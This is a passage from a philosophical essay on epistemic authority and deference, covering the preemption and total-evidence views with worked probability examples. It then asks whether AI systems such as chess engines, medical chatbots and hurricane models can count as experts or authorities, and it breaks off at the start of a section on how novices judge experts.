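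Jäger (2022) notes in *Epistemic Authority* that Zagzebski does not ask people to ignore the reasons that an expert's word preempts. The patient may go on thinking about her aunt, as long as this doesn't change her confidence in the dose. So even someone who fully accepts preemption can do the kind of thinking that Matheson recommends, because that thinking doesn't settle what she believes.

Keren objects that the truth thesis sets too low a standard. He imagines ignorant Al, who is very likely to be wrong on some question, and sophomore Sue, who is only slightly less likely to be wrong. Al is more likely to be right if he believes Sue than if he works it out himself, but he should believe neither her nor himself. If someone asked him how he knew, "everyone else I could have asked was worse" would not be an adequate answer. Zagzebski had already accepted that the thesis needs a qualification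 of this kind. Keren suggests that Al would also need grounds for thinking that Sue has good reasons for her view.

### The track-record argument

Raz's main argument for preemption concerns a man deciding whether to sell some shares, who knows only that his financial adviser makes the right decision more often than he does. If he always follows her, he will make mistakes exactly as often as she does, but if he sometimes overrules her, his error rate will fall between hers and the rate he would have deciding alone. Raz concluded that he can match her "only by allowing the authority's judgment to preempt mine altogether".

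Suppose an authority answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a layperson 60%. If the layperson always follows the authority, she is right 90% of the time. If she instead uses her own answer on a randomly chosen fifth of the questions, her accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84%.

But nobody who holds the total evidence view recommends choosing at random. They recommend weighing, and the same numbers show what correct weighing would involve. Assume that yes and no are equally likely beforehand and that the two people's errors are independent. Over 1,000 questions:

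- They disagree on 420. The authority is right on 360 of these (0.9 × 0.4) and the layperson on 60 (0.1 × 0.6), so the authority is right about 86% of the time.
- They agree on 580. Both are right on 540 (0.9 × 0.6) and both are wrong on 40 (0.1 × 0.4), so they are right about 93% of the time.

A layperson who weighs correctly therefore always gives the authority's answer, just as she would if she preempted, and is right the same 90% of the time. Only her confidence differs. Someone who preempts is always 90% sure, while someone who weighs is 93% sure when her own judgment agreed with the authority's and 86% sure when it didn't. Suppose the person who weighs would have an operation only if she were at least 90% sure she needed it. She would go ahead if she had already agreed with the authority, and get a second opinion if she hadn't.

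Raz's argument therefore counts against overruling an authority on a hunch, but not against properly weighing the authority's view alongside one's own reasons. A defender of preemption can answer that people give their own opinions too much weight, and that someone who knows she does this may do better with a flat rule of deferring. That seems a good reason to adopt preemption as a policy in some areas, but because it rests on a human weakness, it would not show that preemption is part of what authority is.

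Keren also objects that the shares example leaves out an option. Not deciding whether to sell has the same result as not selling, but someone who is unsure what to believe can suspend judgement. In the example above, the layperson could suspend judgement on the 420 questions where she and the authority disagree. She would then hold 40 false beliefs instead of 100, but would give up 360 true ones. This is worth doing only if a false belief is more than six times as bad as a true belief is good. Zagzebski replied that the authority can also suspend judgement, and that a person will do best by following the authority in this too. She allowed that someone who hates falsehood much more than she loves truth might reasonably suspend judgement more often. Her reply works if the authority knows when to be unsure, but it leaves out the extra information that the disagreement itself provides.

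### A very wide gap

Now suppose that the authority is right 99.9% of the time and the layperson is still right 60% of the time.

| | Authority right 90% | Authority right 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if the layperson always follows | 90% | 99.9% |
| Accuracy if she overrides on a random fifth | 84% | about 92% |
| Chance the authority is right when they disagree | about 86% | about 99.85% |
| Chance the authority is right when they agree | about 93% | about 99.93% |

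With the better authority, someone who preempts and someone who weighs will differ in confidence by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the two views become the same in practice. Suspending judgement on every disagreement would mean giving up about 400 true beliefs per 1,000 questions to avoid less than one false one. Jäger reports that several critics of preemption similarly allow it when a person is clueless and knows the authority to be highly reliable, though they reject it as a general account of authority.

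The authority is wrong in about one in 670 disagreements and one in 1,500 agreements, so a disagreement may still be worth checking when a single mistake would be catastrophic.

All this assumes that the layperson and the authority make errors independently and that the starting odds are even. If both learned from the same faulty textbook, they will tend to share its mistakes, so their agreement means less. The starting odds matter too. If a disease affects one person in 1,000 and a test for it is wrong once in 1,000 times, whether or not the person is ill, about half of the positive results will be wrong. A good doctor allows for the disease's rarity before giving an opinion, but someone who reads only the test result has to do that herself.

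The layperson's 60% is also an average, and she may be nearly infallible on some questions, such as whether she had breakfast. She would need to be more than 99.9% reliable on a particular question to outweigh the better authority, and she is that reliable on some questions about her own life.

The most demanding assumption is that the person deciding whether to defer knows how accurate the authority is. Suppose she is 95% sure that a system is right 99.9% of the time on questions of this kind, and thinks that otherwise it is no better than a coin toss. The chance that its answer is right is then about 97.4%, or about 96% if she disagrees with it. If she were instead 95% sure that the system was always right, the first figure would rise only to 97.5%, so she would gain far more from better evidence about its track record than from a better system.

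### What the authority hasn't considered

Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Joseph Bocheński about training as a pilot. Bocheński's instructor asked him to plan a long flight. After careful calculations, Bocheński decided to pass point A at 9,500 feet and go on to point B. The instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, said 5,500 feet was enough, and told him to go by C and D instead. Bocheński asked why. The instructor got into his plane without answering and took off, and Bocheński eventually followed.

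The instructor probably hadn't considered Bocheński's reasons, which may have been good. Jäger argues that authorities are not omniscient, so a layperson who drops her own reasons may drop something the authority needed to know. Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann, who defend preemption, reply that if the layperson has a way of finding the answer that is at least as good as the authority's, the question is no longer within the authority's domain. For example, if an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight, and a layperson looks up at a clear sky and sees nothing, she may trust her eyes, because astronomers don't see better than anyone else.

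Jäger answers that the astronomer would then, oddly, lose her authority by being right, since a layperson who looks up and sees the comet has again used a method as good as the astronomer's. This seems less damaging than Jäger suggests. Someone who can see the comet no longer needs the astronomer's word that it is there, but seeing it gives her no reason to distrust the astronomer about the next one. The reply Jäger is answering also leaves the layperson to work out, question by question, where the authority's domain ends, without deferring to the authority.

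Grundmann's later defence, *Preemptive Authority*, includes the limits from the start. He imagines a pupil, Sara, whose teacher tells her that, according to Einstein, it is not simply true or false that two events happen at the same time. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise. But Einstein had the same experience and was much better at working out what followed from it. If Sara adds her experience to his conclusion, she counts it twice and moves away from a judgement she regards as better than her own. Grundmann compares her with a man who sees widgets that look red and then learns that they are under a red light. The widgets still look red, but this no longer gives him any evidence about their colour.

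On this account, an expert's word replaces a layperson's reasons only if the layperson has no grounds for thinking that:

1. she has evidence from the expert's field that the expert hasn't considered;
2. the expert's judgement depends on considerations from outside that field;
3. the evidence allows more than one reasonable conclusion.

The cardiologist surely knows that some people bleed on these drugs, so the patient no longer needs to weigh her worry about her aunt separately, unless a bleeding disorder runs in the family and nobody has told the cardiologist. Her falls while riding still count as a reason of her own until she mentions them to the cardiologist.

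In the earlier arithmetic, the layperson could be 93% sure when she and the authority agreed because her judgement added information. If everything she knows is in notes that the cardiologist has read and weighed correctly, her agreement adds nothing, and Grundmann is right that she should simply adopt the cardiologist's confidence. But experts make slips, and two people who add up the same column of figures can catch each other's mistakes even though they have the same evidence. Sharing all the evidence is therefore not quite enough for preemption.

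Hicks (2023), in *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy*, thinks that such limits make the view uninteresting. One of his examples is the AIDS activist group ACT-UP, whose members had no formal scientific training but became experts on the disease. The public health authorities were competent but did not respond to what the activists told them. A defender of preemption could say that the officials weren't authorities on those matters because they lacked some of the evidence, but then preemption gives no guidance in the cases Hicks cares about. Hicks is right that a definition can't settle such disputes. Still, the activists' position fits Grundmann's first condition well, because they had evidence and good grounds for thinking that the officials had not considered it.

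### Trusting the wrong people

Zagzebski's theses start from a person's own judgement about whom to trust, and that judgement can be corrupt. Jennifer Lackey's objection, as Jäger presents it, concerns people brought up by terrorists, white supremacists or misguided religious leaders. Such a person may conscientiously judge that her leaders are more likely than she is to find the truth. She may also be right that what they teach her will survive her reflection, since they taught her how to reflect. If she then lets their word replace her own reasons, she has no grounds left for rejecting it.

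Jäger, a critic of preemption, thinks an objective definition of authority avoids this problem. If an authority must actually be in a much better position to get the truth, a racist preacher isn't one, whatever his followers believe, and preemption does not apply to him. This protects the thesis from the objection but doesn't help the followers, because, as Jäger acknowledges, a false authority looks just like a real one to them.

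Grundmann argues that an expert's word replaces only reasons from the expert's own field. A layperson can still use logic and what she knows about other subjects and other experts' views. For example, a patient prescribed 4,000 pills an hour for life can refuse without any medical knowledge, by reasoning that she would have heard of it if doctors ever prescribed such quantities. But Grundmann concedes that such reasoning fails in a community with no outside information. If everyone there trusts a pastor who teaches that women are morally inferior to men, and nobody has ever heard a moral authority disagree, he accepts that they should believe the pastor, because rational beliefs can be false.

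Many readers will take this as a reason to reject the preemption view. The total evidence view does better here, though perhaps not by much. A woman in the congregation can count what she knows of her mother and sisters as evidence against what the pastor says. But whether that evidence outweighs his word depends on how reliable she thinks he is, which her upbringing also determined. If she thinks he is right 99.9% of the time, weighing the evidence will leave her with nearly the same beliefs as letting his word replace her own reasons.

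### Good reasons that no longer count

Preemption also applies when a person and an authority agree, and Jäger finds this especially hard to accept. Suppose a pharmacy student has soundly reasoned from the patient's kidney results that the patient should have the reduced dose, and the cardiologist then says the same. Under preemption, the student must now base her belief on the cardiologist's word instead of her own reasoning. Jäger describes this as unhinging a proper basis, and thinks it looks like a step backwards. It would also defeat the purpose of a good teacher, who wants students to see where their own reasons were right or wrong. His earlier article, *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), calls Zagzebski's view a "Hobbesian approach", after Hobbes, who wanted subjects to hand over their right to govern themselves.

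People may not even be able to keep a reason in mind, think it a good one and stop it from influencing them. Zagzebski agrees that the psychology of preemption needs close investigation. Grundmann's red widgets example suggests that people can stop a reason from influencing them when they know what is wrong with it, but the student has found nothing wrong with hers.

Keren disputes Jäger's objection, and his own case for preemption starts from trust. Parents who install hidden cameras in every room don't trust the babysitter, even if they think she is probably reliable. To trust someone is to see her trustworthiness as a reason not to take certain precautions against her. He argues that weighing all of one's own evidence before believing a speaker is such a precaution. He supports this by comparing the criticisms that speakers can make of their listeners. If Trevor says "Trust me" and we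 believe him without checking, he can't then complain that we didn't check. If Esther instead just offers us good evidence, she can complain that we should have looked at the rest before making up our minds.

This seems a fair description of full trust, but Jäger replies that it doesn't show when full trust is rational, and that trust comes in degrees. Parents without cameras will still notice if their child is afraid of the babysitter. The patient can trust the cardiologist enough not to go through every trial herself, without ruling out that something she knows could count against the advice. The student's case is different because she had done her reasoning before the cardiologist spoke, so keeping it wouldn't be a precaution against anyone.

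### Lange on deferring to AI

Lange applies this debate to AI, assuming that some systems can be authorities and asking whether their outputs should replace a user's reasons. He rejects preemption because he thinks AI makes each of the usual objections to it stronger. He does so even though the case for preemption looks even better than it does with human experts, since a system may be more accurate, doesn't get tired and has no career to protect.

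Users can't inspect how an opaque system reached its answer, and its record is impressive, so they may wrongly assume that it has already taken their own reasons into account. A system can also shape what its users see and read, which makes it harder for them to discover that they are trusting the wrong source. People can often reconstruct a human expert's reasons because they share enough of her way of thinking. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of a machine's unexplained verdict is left with no grounds that she can see.

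The worry about unconsidered reasons is partly a prediction that users will assume too much, and it doesn't show that careful users should reject preemption. It also applies less to chatbots than to the image classifiers Lange often has in mind, because a user can tell a chatbot her reasons and ask whether they change its answer, whereas Bocheński's instructor flew off without answering. Chatbots also explain their answers, although an explanation may not match how the system reached its conclusion. Lange's point about shaping what people read seems the most serious, because it could corrupt the evidence a person would use to check her source.

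He proposes a total evidence view in which the output counts as one reason among others. In practice, the user should withhold or reconsider deference under four conditions:

1. **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
2. **Undermined reliability:** there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
3. **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
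4. **Novel evidence:** the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange allows a layperson to give her own reasons some weight when one of his conditions applies, and otherwise has her defer to the expert. This puts him much closer to his opponents than the names of the views suggest. Grundmann also lets a layperson resist when other experts disagree or when she has evidence that the expert lacks. When none of Lange's conditions applies, a user following either philosopher would adopt the AI's answer.

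Lange thinks few current systems easily qualify for such deference. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its field, continuing checks on that accuracy, and some way for users to notice when one of the four conditions applies. He says well-tested medical imaging systems are among those that come close.

### Hurricane forecasts

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, who began using AI models in June 2025, are in roughly the position that Lange describes. According to The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025's huge hurricanes*, the center's review of that year's Atlantic season found that Google DeepMind's model "slightly outperformed" its official forecasts of storms' tracks between 12 and 72 hours ahead, and was about as good at forecasting their strength. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) makes the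 broader claim that AI models beat the official forecast at nearly every range. The center's finding is safer to rely on because it is more specific and the center had no reason to overstate a competitor's accuracy.

The model did well again in October 2026, when Hurricane Isaias hit Florida. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first predicted that the storm would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Michael Lowry, a hurricane expert who has advised the center, told Meszaros that DeepMind's was by far the best-performing computer model anyone had seen.

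The center's specialists still decide on the forecast. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), an AFP report, quotes the center's operations chief, Dan Brown, as saying that individual models can "wildly flip" their predictions from one run to the next. Specialists judge which models best capture a particular storm and blend them. They also use live data from aircraft and satellites to work out the storm's current structure, which he says an algorithm doesn't do. These reasons fit three of Lange's conditions: the flips are evidence of unreliability, the other models are conflicting authorities, and the live data may be evidence the model doesn't have.

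Brown concludes that the specialist is "more important than ever", but the 2025 figures only partly support him. The official forecasts drew on the specialists' judgement, yet at ranges of 12 to 72 hours they were slightly less accurate than DeepMind's model. On balance, the specialists' departures from the model's tracks made those forecasts a little worse, as Raz would have expected. But the specialists could hardly have known this in advance, because the model had no full season's record until the season ended. The National Weather Service points out that a new model's reliability takes a long time to evaluate, and that traditional models did better in some cases.

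Blending forecasts also makes sense when the gap in their accuracy is small. If two forecasts of a storm's position are equally good and their errors are independent, averaging them typically reduces the error by about 29%. The center has accordingly added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids, which combine several models. But if one forecast's typical error is a tenth of the other's, the best blend gives the worse forecast about 1% of the weight and reduces the better one's error by only half a per cent. A simple average would have about five times the better forecast's error. Specialists with a model that good would have little reason to adjust its tracks, unless they had information the model didn't use.

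### How much reasoning is left

Lange argues that his view keeps people thinking and protects expert skills, because users have to watch for the four conditions. Watching for them takes real work with today's systems, as the hurricane specialists show. It is less clear how much of that work would remain if a system were far better than everyone in nearly every field and people knew it.

A domain mismatch would be rare, because the system would be weak in few fields. Evidence of unreliability would also be scarce. If the system were right 99.9% of the time, someone who asked it ten questions a day would get a wrong answer about once in a hundred days, and usually couldn't tell which one it was. A doctor could not catch such an error with skills she had stopped practising, so Lange's view requires her to keep practising them, even though she would very rarely need them.

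No human would count as a conflicting authority, but another AI system might. Two systems that were each right 99.9% of the time and made independent errors would disagree on about two yes-or-no questions in 1,000. A person who asked ten questions a day would meet a disagreement about once every fifty days and might settle it by asking a third system.

Of the conditions for relying on one's own reasons, having evidence the expert lacks would last longest as AI becomes more capable. A system that has more knowledge about hearts than anyone may still lack the information that a particular patient rides. Once she provides it, on her own or in response to a question, the condition no longer applies.

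## Whether an AI system can be an expert in the sense people are

Lange's rule for deferring to AI assumes that some AI systems can be epistemic authorities. Several philosophers deny this, and some say that no AI system can be an expert either. If they are right, the reply from experts may rest on a bad comparison. People may have kept reasoning for themselves in a world with doctors and lawyers because those experts have something that machines lack.

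Two examples help to test this. One is a chess engine, which takes a position and gives its highest-rated move, a score and the predicted continuation. The best engines have been stronger than any human player for about twenty years. The other is a chatbot that answers medical questions. A woman writes that her ankles have swollen every evening since she started a new blood pressure tablet. The chatbot answers that this tablet often causes swelling because it widens small arteries, so that fluid leaks into the tissue, and asks whether she is also short of breath.

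### Knowing, helping and understanding

The philosopher Alvin Goldman defines an expert mainly by her true beliefs. She must have many about her field, and having more than most people is not enough. Otherwise, someone who had read one book on astronomy would be an expert in a village where nobody else had read any. She must also be able to use what she knows to answer new questions. *Do we perceive Large Language Models as Epistemic Experts?* (2024) cites this last condition as a reason it is complicated to call language models experts.

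Newer systems have mostly removed the doubt about whether AI can handle new questions. Chess engines do so in nearly every game, since most games soon reach a position that nobody has played before, and language models have helped to solve long-open problems in mathematics. It is harder to say whether they meet the requirement that an expert have beliefs. Taken literally, that requirement probably excludes both kinds of system, but if a large stock of accurate answers is enough, a chess engine easily qualifies, and so does a good chatbot on common medical questions. Whether these systems count as experts then depends on a question in the philosophy of mind that has no effect on how often their answers are right.

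The philosopher Michel Croce, like Jäger, puts more weight on the person who asks. On such accounts, an authority must be able and ready to help someone else find out what she wants to know, so an expert who never answers questions isn't an authority for anyone. The chess engine helps a player who wants the best move, but it does less for one who wants to know why her own move was bad. She can play that move and see how the engine refutes it, but she has to work out the general idea herself. The chatbot is much better at this, because it can explain the swelling again in simpler words at any hour. But its makers gave it this readiness to help and can change it. If they adjusted it to keep people chatting, the woman might get longer and less useful answers without knowing why.

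In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems don't have. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the intellectual abilities and character of the person who has it. According to *New Publication*, a notice from IBME, an ethics institute at the University of Zurich, this applies to language models too, which can have only "weak authority" in certain contexts.

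The chess engine fits their argument well, since it finds moves that a grandmaster would miss but can't discuss the ideas behind them. The chatbot fits less well, because it can tell the woman whether half a tablet would cause less swelling, or why a water tablet probably wouldn't help, and teachers accept such answers as evidence that a student understands.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that written reasoning is misleading evidence of understanding when it comes from a machine. Many models write out reasoning steps before they answer, and the paper cites studies in which those steps did not faithfully represent the process that produced the answer. This is a good reason not to treat the steps as a record of what happened inside the system, but a weaker reason to deny that the system understands anything, because people also give wrong accounts of how they reached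 conclusions they understand well.

Ferrario and his co-authors do give AI a role in expertise. They argue that when a person successfully makes a system part of her own thinking, the two form a hybrid agent that can be both an expert and an authority. Trust, and any duty to defer, should then be directed at the hybrid. If this were right, there would be a human expert wherever people ought to defer, which would considerably limit how far AI displaced human reasoning.

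Chess makes it hard to accept that people should defer to a human and an AI together rather than to the AI alone. A grandmaster who lets an engine choose her moves probably adds very little, and she will usually do worse if she overrules it on a hunch. Someone who only wants the best move has no reason to defer to the pair rather than to the engine. Deferring to the pair is more plausible in medicine, where a doctor can examine a patient's ankles and notice that only one is swollen, which might mean a blood clot. But the reason to include the doctor is that she improves the answers, not that a source must have understanding before anyone should listen to it.

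An AI system could also be an authority without being an expert, as a medical student can be for a man with a cough. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* points out that people can rely on experts without believing them on their authority. For example, a man can hire an electrician to find a fault and believe her only when the lights come back on.

### Authorities without beliefs

Rico Hauswald has made the best-known case that AI systems can be authorities. He noticed that a person's relationship with a language model closely resembles a novice's with an expert. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) sets out the problem he sees with calling these models authorities. On the standard view, an authority knows or understands much more about a subject than a novice does. Language models seem to lack beliefs, and without beliefs they can't know anything. One must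 therefore deny that they are authorities, credit them with beliefs, or change the standard view.

Hauswald changes the standard view so that deferring to a source means taking facts about it, such as a chatbot's outputs, as signs that certain claims are true. The signs must be reliably connected with the truth and strong enough that a person should believe what they suggest. The source doesn't have to believe anything, so the chess engine qualifies, and so does the chatbot on any subject where its answers are reliable enough.

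Bell, in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that the definition is too broad. A tree's rings are a reliable sign of its age, so the definition would make them an authority on it. Hauswald could require an authority to answer many different questions about a field, which would exclude tree rings and keep both the engine and the chatbot. Bell's broader complaint is that new definitions don't help anyone decide what to do. When two chatbots disagree, agreeing to call both of them authorities doesn't make it easier to choose between them.

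Bell would leave the definitions alone, treat an AI system as a human speaker on a particular question, and then look for differences that undermine the comparison. Someone choosing between two disagreeing experts can sensibly ask about their records, their biases and what other experts think. The same questions apply to two disagreeing chatbots. The chatbots' lack of beliefs doesn't seem to matter to the choice, but their training data might.

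### Standing behind an answer

One of Mizrahi's two arguments against Hauswald is that language models are "bullshit machines". The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for talk produced without concern for whether it is true, and Mizrahi argues that a source of it doesn't deserve epistemic respect. Hauswald's reply in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective is titled *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?*, which seems the right question. A salesman who doesn't care about the truth is unreliable because he cares about something else, usually a sale, and will say whatever gets him one. A chess engine doesn't care about anything, but its moves are still excellent. Indifference to truth is a reason to examine a source's record closely, but once someone has done that, the indifference adds little to the assessment of its reliability.

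Mizrahi also argues that an authority must be able to take responsibility for what it produces, and that language models can't. A related doubt is whether machines can give testimony. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2020) discusses "quasi-testimony" as a name for what machines do instead. A doctor who tells a patient that a tablet is safe vouches for that claim, so the patient can demand her reasons, complain about her or take her to court.

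Nobody minds that a chess engine can't be held responsible for its moves, because a bad move can only lose a game and anyone can look up the engine's results. Responsibility matters much more with the chatbot. If the woman's swelling is the beginning of heart failure and the chatbot misses it, she can't hold the chatbot responsible. She may be able to sue the company that made it, but nobody there considered her case. Mizrahi has found a real difference, but it doesn't make the chatbot's answer any less likely to be true. It seems a better argument for making a person responsible for medical decisions than for denying that the chatbot is an authority.

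### Trust and reliance

Answerability is also part of what separates trust from reliance. The philosopher Annette Baier argued in 1986 that someone we trust can betray us, while something we merely rely on can only disappoint us. A climber has no complaint against a rope that snaps, but her partner wrongs her if he drops her because he was looking at his phone.

In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig argued that science depends on trust in this moral sense. He had earlier held that a layperson must have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons. In the later paper he argued that this requires the expert to be competent, truthful, careful and honest with herself about the limits of her competence. Most of these are matters of character. None of the 99 physicists who measured charmed particles could repeat all the others' work, so each had to believe that the others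 hadn't made up their numbers. Hardwig called the trustworthiness of a community's members "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge".

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that AI doesn't fit into this picture:

1. Scientists depend on work that they can't check, so they have to trust whoever did it.
2. They can trust only someone who is able to take responsibility for the work.
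3. An instrument can't take responsibility, but a scientist who doesn't understand her instrument can trust the people who designed it and do understand it.
4. Nobody fully understands how certain AI systems reach their results, including the people who built them.
5. So when scientists depend on these systems, there is nobody they can trust to take informed responsibility for the results.

The fourth step concerns opacity. Most drivers don't understand how their cars work, but they could take a course in mechanics. Koskinen borrows from Paul Humphreys the idea of essential opacity, which applies to processes too fast and complex for any human to follow. She illustrates the danger with a small printed patch of swirling colours that researchers designed. When they put it in a scene, image classifiers labelled the scene a toaster, whatever else was in it. The reason isn't entirely clear. A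 scientist would notice if a classifier labelled a seagull a toaster, but she could easily miss a subtler mistake.

Koskinen considers whether a scientist and an AI system might form a single extended agent, much as a notebook can serve as part of someone's memory. Some philosophers who accept extended agents require the human to be able to notice when something goes wrong, which she often can't do with an opaque system. Others drop this requirement but expect her to accept the system's outputs more or less automatically, which careful scientists don't do. The hybrid agent described in *Experts or Authorities?* has the same problem if "successfully" making a system part of one's thinking involves being able to monitor it. The remaining option is to treat the AI system as a "quasi-agent" that fills the role of a colleague but doesn't have a colleague's responsibilities.

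### Replies to Koskinen

In the reply *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) argues that people can take responsibility for things they don't fully understand. The father of a three-year-old can't explain everything the boy does, but he is usually liable if the boy breaks a neighbour's window. Similarly, developers can design, monitor and control an AI system so that it works reliably without knowing everything that happens inside. Peters worries that Koskinen's view would give developers an excuse when their products go wrong.

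In her response, Koskinen accepts that developers are morally responsible for their systems, but says they still can't vouch for individual results in the way scientists need. Similarly, a father may have to pay for a neighbour's broken window, but the neighbour wouldn't take the son's word for who broke it just because the father is liable.

Peters argues more convincingly that human minds are opaque too, even to their owners, and scientists trust one another anyway. *Living with Uncertainty* describes a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She can point to deposits in one region and mention her training on thousands of scans and her very accurate record, but she can't show that nothing else influenced her. Developers can give similar support for a classifier by highlighting the parts of the scan that seem to have affected its answer, then covering them to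 see whether the answer changes. Peters argues that if this kind of support is enough for trusting her, it should be enough for trusting the classifier. He also suggests that trust comes in degrees, so science that uses opaque AI might deserve somewhat less trust, but still some.

This seems right about ordinary accuracy, but AI mistakes are less well understood than human ones. After more than a century of radiology, hospitals know the mistakes radiologists usually make, such as missing a second tumour after finding the first. A classifier may make mistakes that no human would and that nobody has thought to look for. Experience with AI systems should gradually make their mistakes better understood, though new systems keep arriving before people have learned how the old ones fail.

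*Of opaque oracles* offers a counterexample to Koskinen from scientific practice: AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The article argues that scientists need good empirical evidence that the system is reliable for the job at hand, and trustworthy researchers who tested it properly, but they don't need anyone who understands how it works internally. On this view, scientists must still trust other people, but the people they trust are the testers.

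The argument works well for proteins because laboratories can determine a protein's shape independently and compare it with the prediction. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of tests. If a system makes no mistakes in 3,000 independent tests on typical cases, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on such cases is below about 0.1%. If only 20 of those tests involve a rare kind of case, we can be equally confident only that its error rate on that kind is below about 14%. Someone who understood how the system worked might be able to tell whether the rare cases were likely to cause trouble, but someone with only the test results would need to test more of those cases.

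*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) argues that AlphaFold's untested predictions are scientific knowledge, and that scientific knowledge can therefore be strongly opaque. Locke would have rejected this, but it extends Hardwig's suggestion that people can know things without having the evidence. The cardiologist's patient had no evidence about the dose, but the pharmacist and the laboratory did. With AlphaFold, there may be nobody who can say why a particular protein should have the predicted shape.

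### Tests and causes in medicine

Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, argue that doctors get their authority from the scientific method behind medical practice, which is used to find empirically grounded causes. Medical AI, by contrast, finds statistical correlations. The paper concludes that as long as the aim of medicine is to find causes, AI should be subject to the authority of medical practice and serve as one more useful tool.

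A program might learn from hospital records that pneumonia patients who also have asthma are less likely to die. This may be true only because doctors send such patients straight to intensive care. If a hospital treated the program as an authority and sent these patients home, some of them would die.

But doctors also use drugs whose workings nobody understands. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* reports London's argument that clinical studies justify using these drugs and can justify using AI in the same way. A trial could compare hospitals that use the pneumonia program with similar hospitals that don't. If more patients survived in the first group, that would be evidence that using the program caused the difference, even though the program itself found only correlations.

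Kerasidou and Kerasidou's argument also applies less well to the medical chatbot than to a program like this one. When the chatbot explains that the tablet widens arteries, it passes on what researchers learned about causes. It may be wrong, and like most family doctors, it did none of the research.

Even if an AI system has done well in a trial, a doctor who can tell a patient only that his scan shows cancer and that the system is usually right isn't well placed to answer his questions. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that opaque AI undermines doctors' knowledge when the stakes are high. Explanations from the system may not solve this problem. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, they tend to change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice without necessarily making them better at spotting bad advice. In one study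 it cites, some participants who saw explanations that conflicted with known medical facts concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

### Both an instrument and an expert

People in these disputes often assume that an AI system must be either an instrument or an expert. Boisseau (2026) argues against comparing AI with experts at all. Majszak and Sartori claim only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, and they reply that Boisseau's objections fail. They also argue that AI is a new kind of case, in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

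People treat older instruments differently from experts. They calibrate a thermometer and then read it, but they listen to a doctor's reasons and can argue with her. They treat a medical chatbot in both ways. Its makers test it on thousands of cases, as they would a thermometer, and a patient with swollen ankles can tell it that she had them before she started her tablets and ask whether that changes its answer. A chess engine is closer to a thermometer, although strong players do something like arguing with it when they try different moves to see whether its evaluation holds up.

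If Majszak and Sartori are right, people may still treat AI systems as authorities, and may be right to, even if the systems are instruments. People would also have two ways to check an AI system, compared with one for a thermometer. Asking it questions is the less dependable way, because a system that is wrong about the swelling may be just as wrong when it defends its answer.

### Which differences matter for displacement

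Following Bell's method, suppose the woman can consult two medical advisers who give the same answers and are equally reliable, but only one of them has beliefs. She has the same amount left to think about whichever she asks. Premise 2, that it is rational to defer to a source known to be more reliable, also applies equally to both. So whether an AI system has beliefs, and whether its answers count as testimony, affects which words we use, but not whether it would displace human reasoning. The same is true of understanding, unless the lack of it causes mistakes, for instance in unusual cases, in which case the two advisers aren't equally reliable.

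Whether someone answers for advice affects how carefully people should check it. Patients can leave some of the checking to a doctor who might lose her licence. If nobody answers for a chatbot's advice, they have more reason to check it themselves, though they may not do so. Even if the technology stayed the same, a government could make companies pay for every harmful answer, which would give patients one less reason to be careful.

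Opacity makes less difference to laypeople than to specialists. A patient can't follow most of a cardiologist's reasoning, just as she can't follow a neural network's. But another cardiologist can follow it, and may find a mistake or learn something to use with other patients. If the reasoning comes from an opaque system, that cardiologist can only test the results. If opaque systems took over most expert work, specialists might still reason a great deal, but more of their reasoning would be about whether the systems were reliable and less about their own subjects.

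The ability to explain and to ask questions probably matters most, and it favours the argument for displacement. The chess engine is a poor imitation of a human expert, and a player who wants to improve still has a lot of work to do because she has to figure out for herself why its moves are good. The chatbot is much more like a doctor, because it gave the woman reasons as well as an answer and asked about her breathing before she thought to mention it.

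## How a non-expert can tell which source deserves deference

Suppose the woman with swollen ankles asks a second chatbot, which tells her that the tablet is probably not to blame and that she should have her heart tested. Both chatbots give reasons, and she doesn't know enough medicine to say whose are better. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked what a person in her position can do. He would call her a novice, someone who has no opinions about the subject that she would trust to settle a disagreement between experts. She has to decide about the tablet long before she could learn enough medicine to judge the reasons herself.

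In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates already wonders whether a man can distinguish a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Hardwig's account of good reasons for trusting an expert left this open. Goldman thought that a novice could sometimes get such reasons from five kinds of evidence:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
2. agreement from other experts;
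3. appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts, including formal qualifications;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. their track records.

### Arguments

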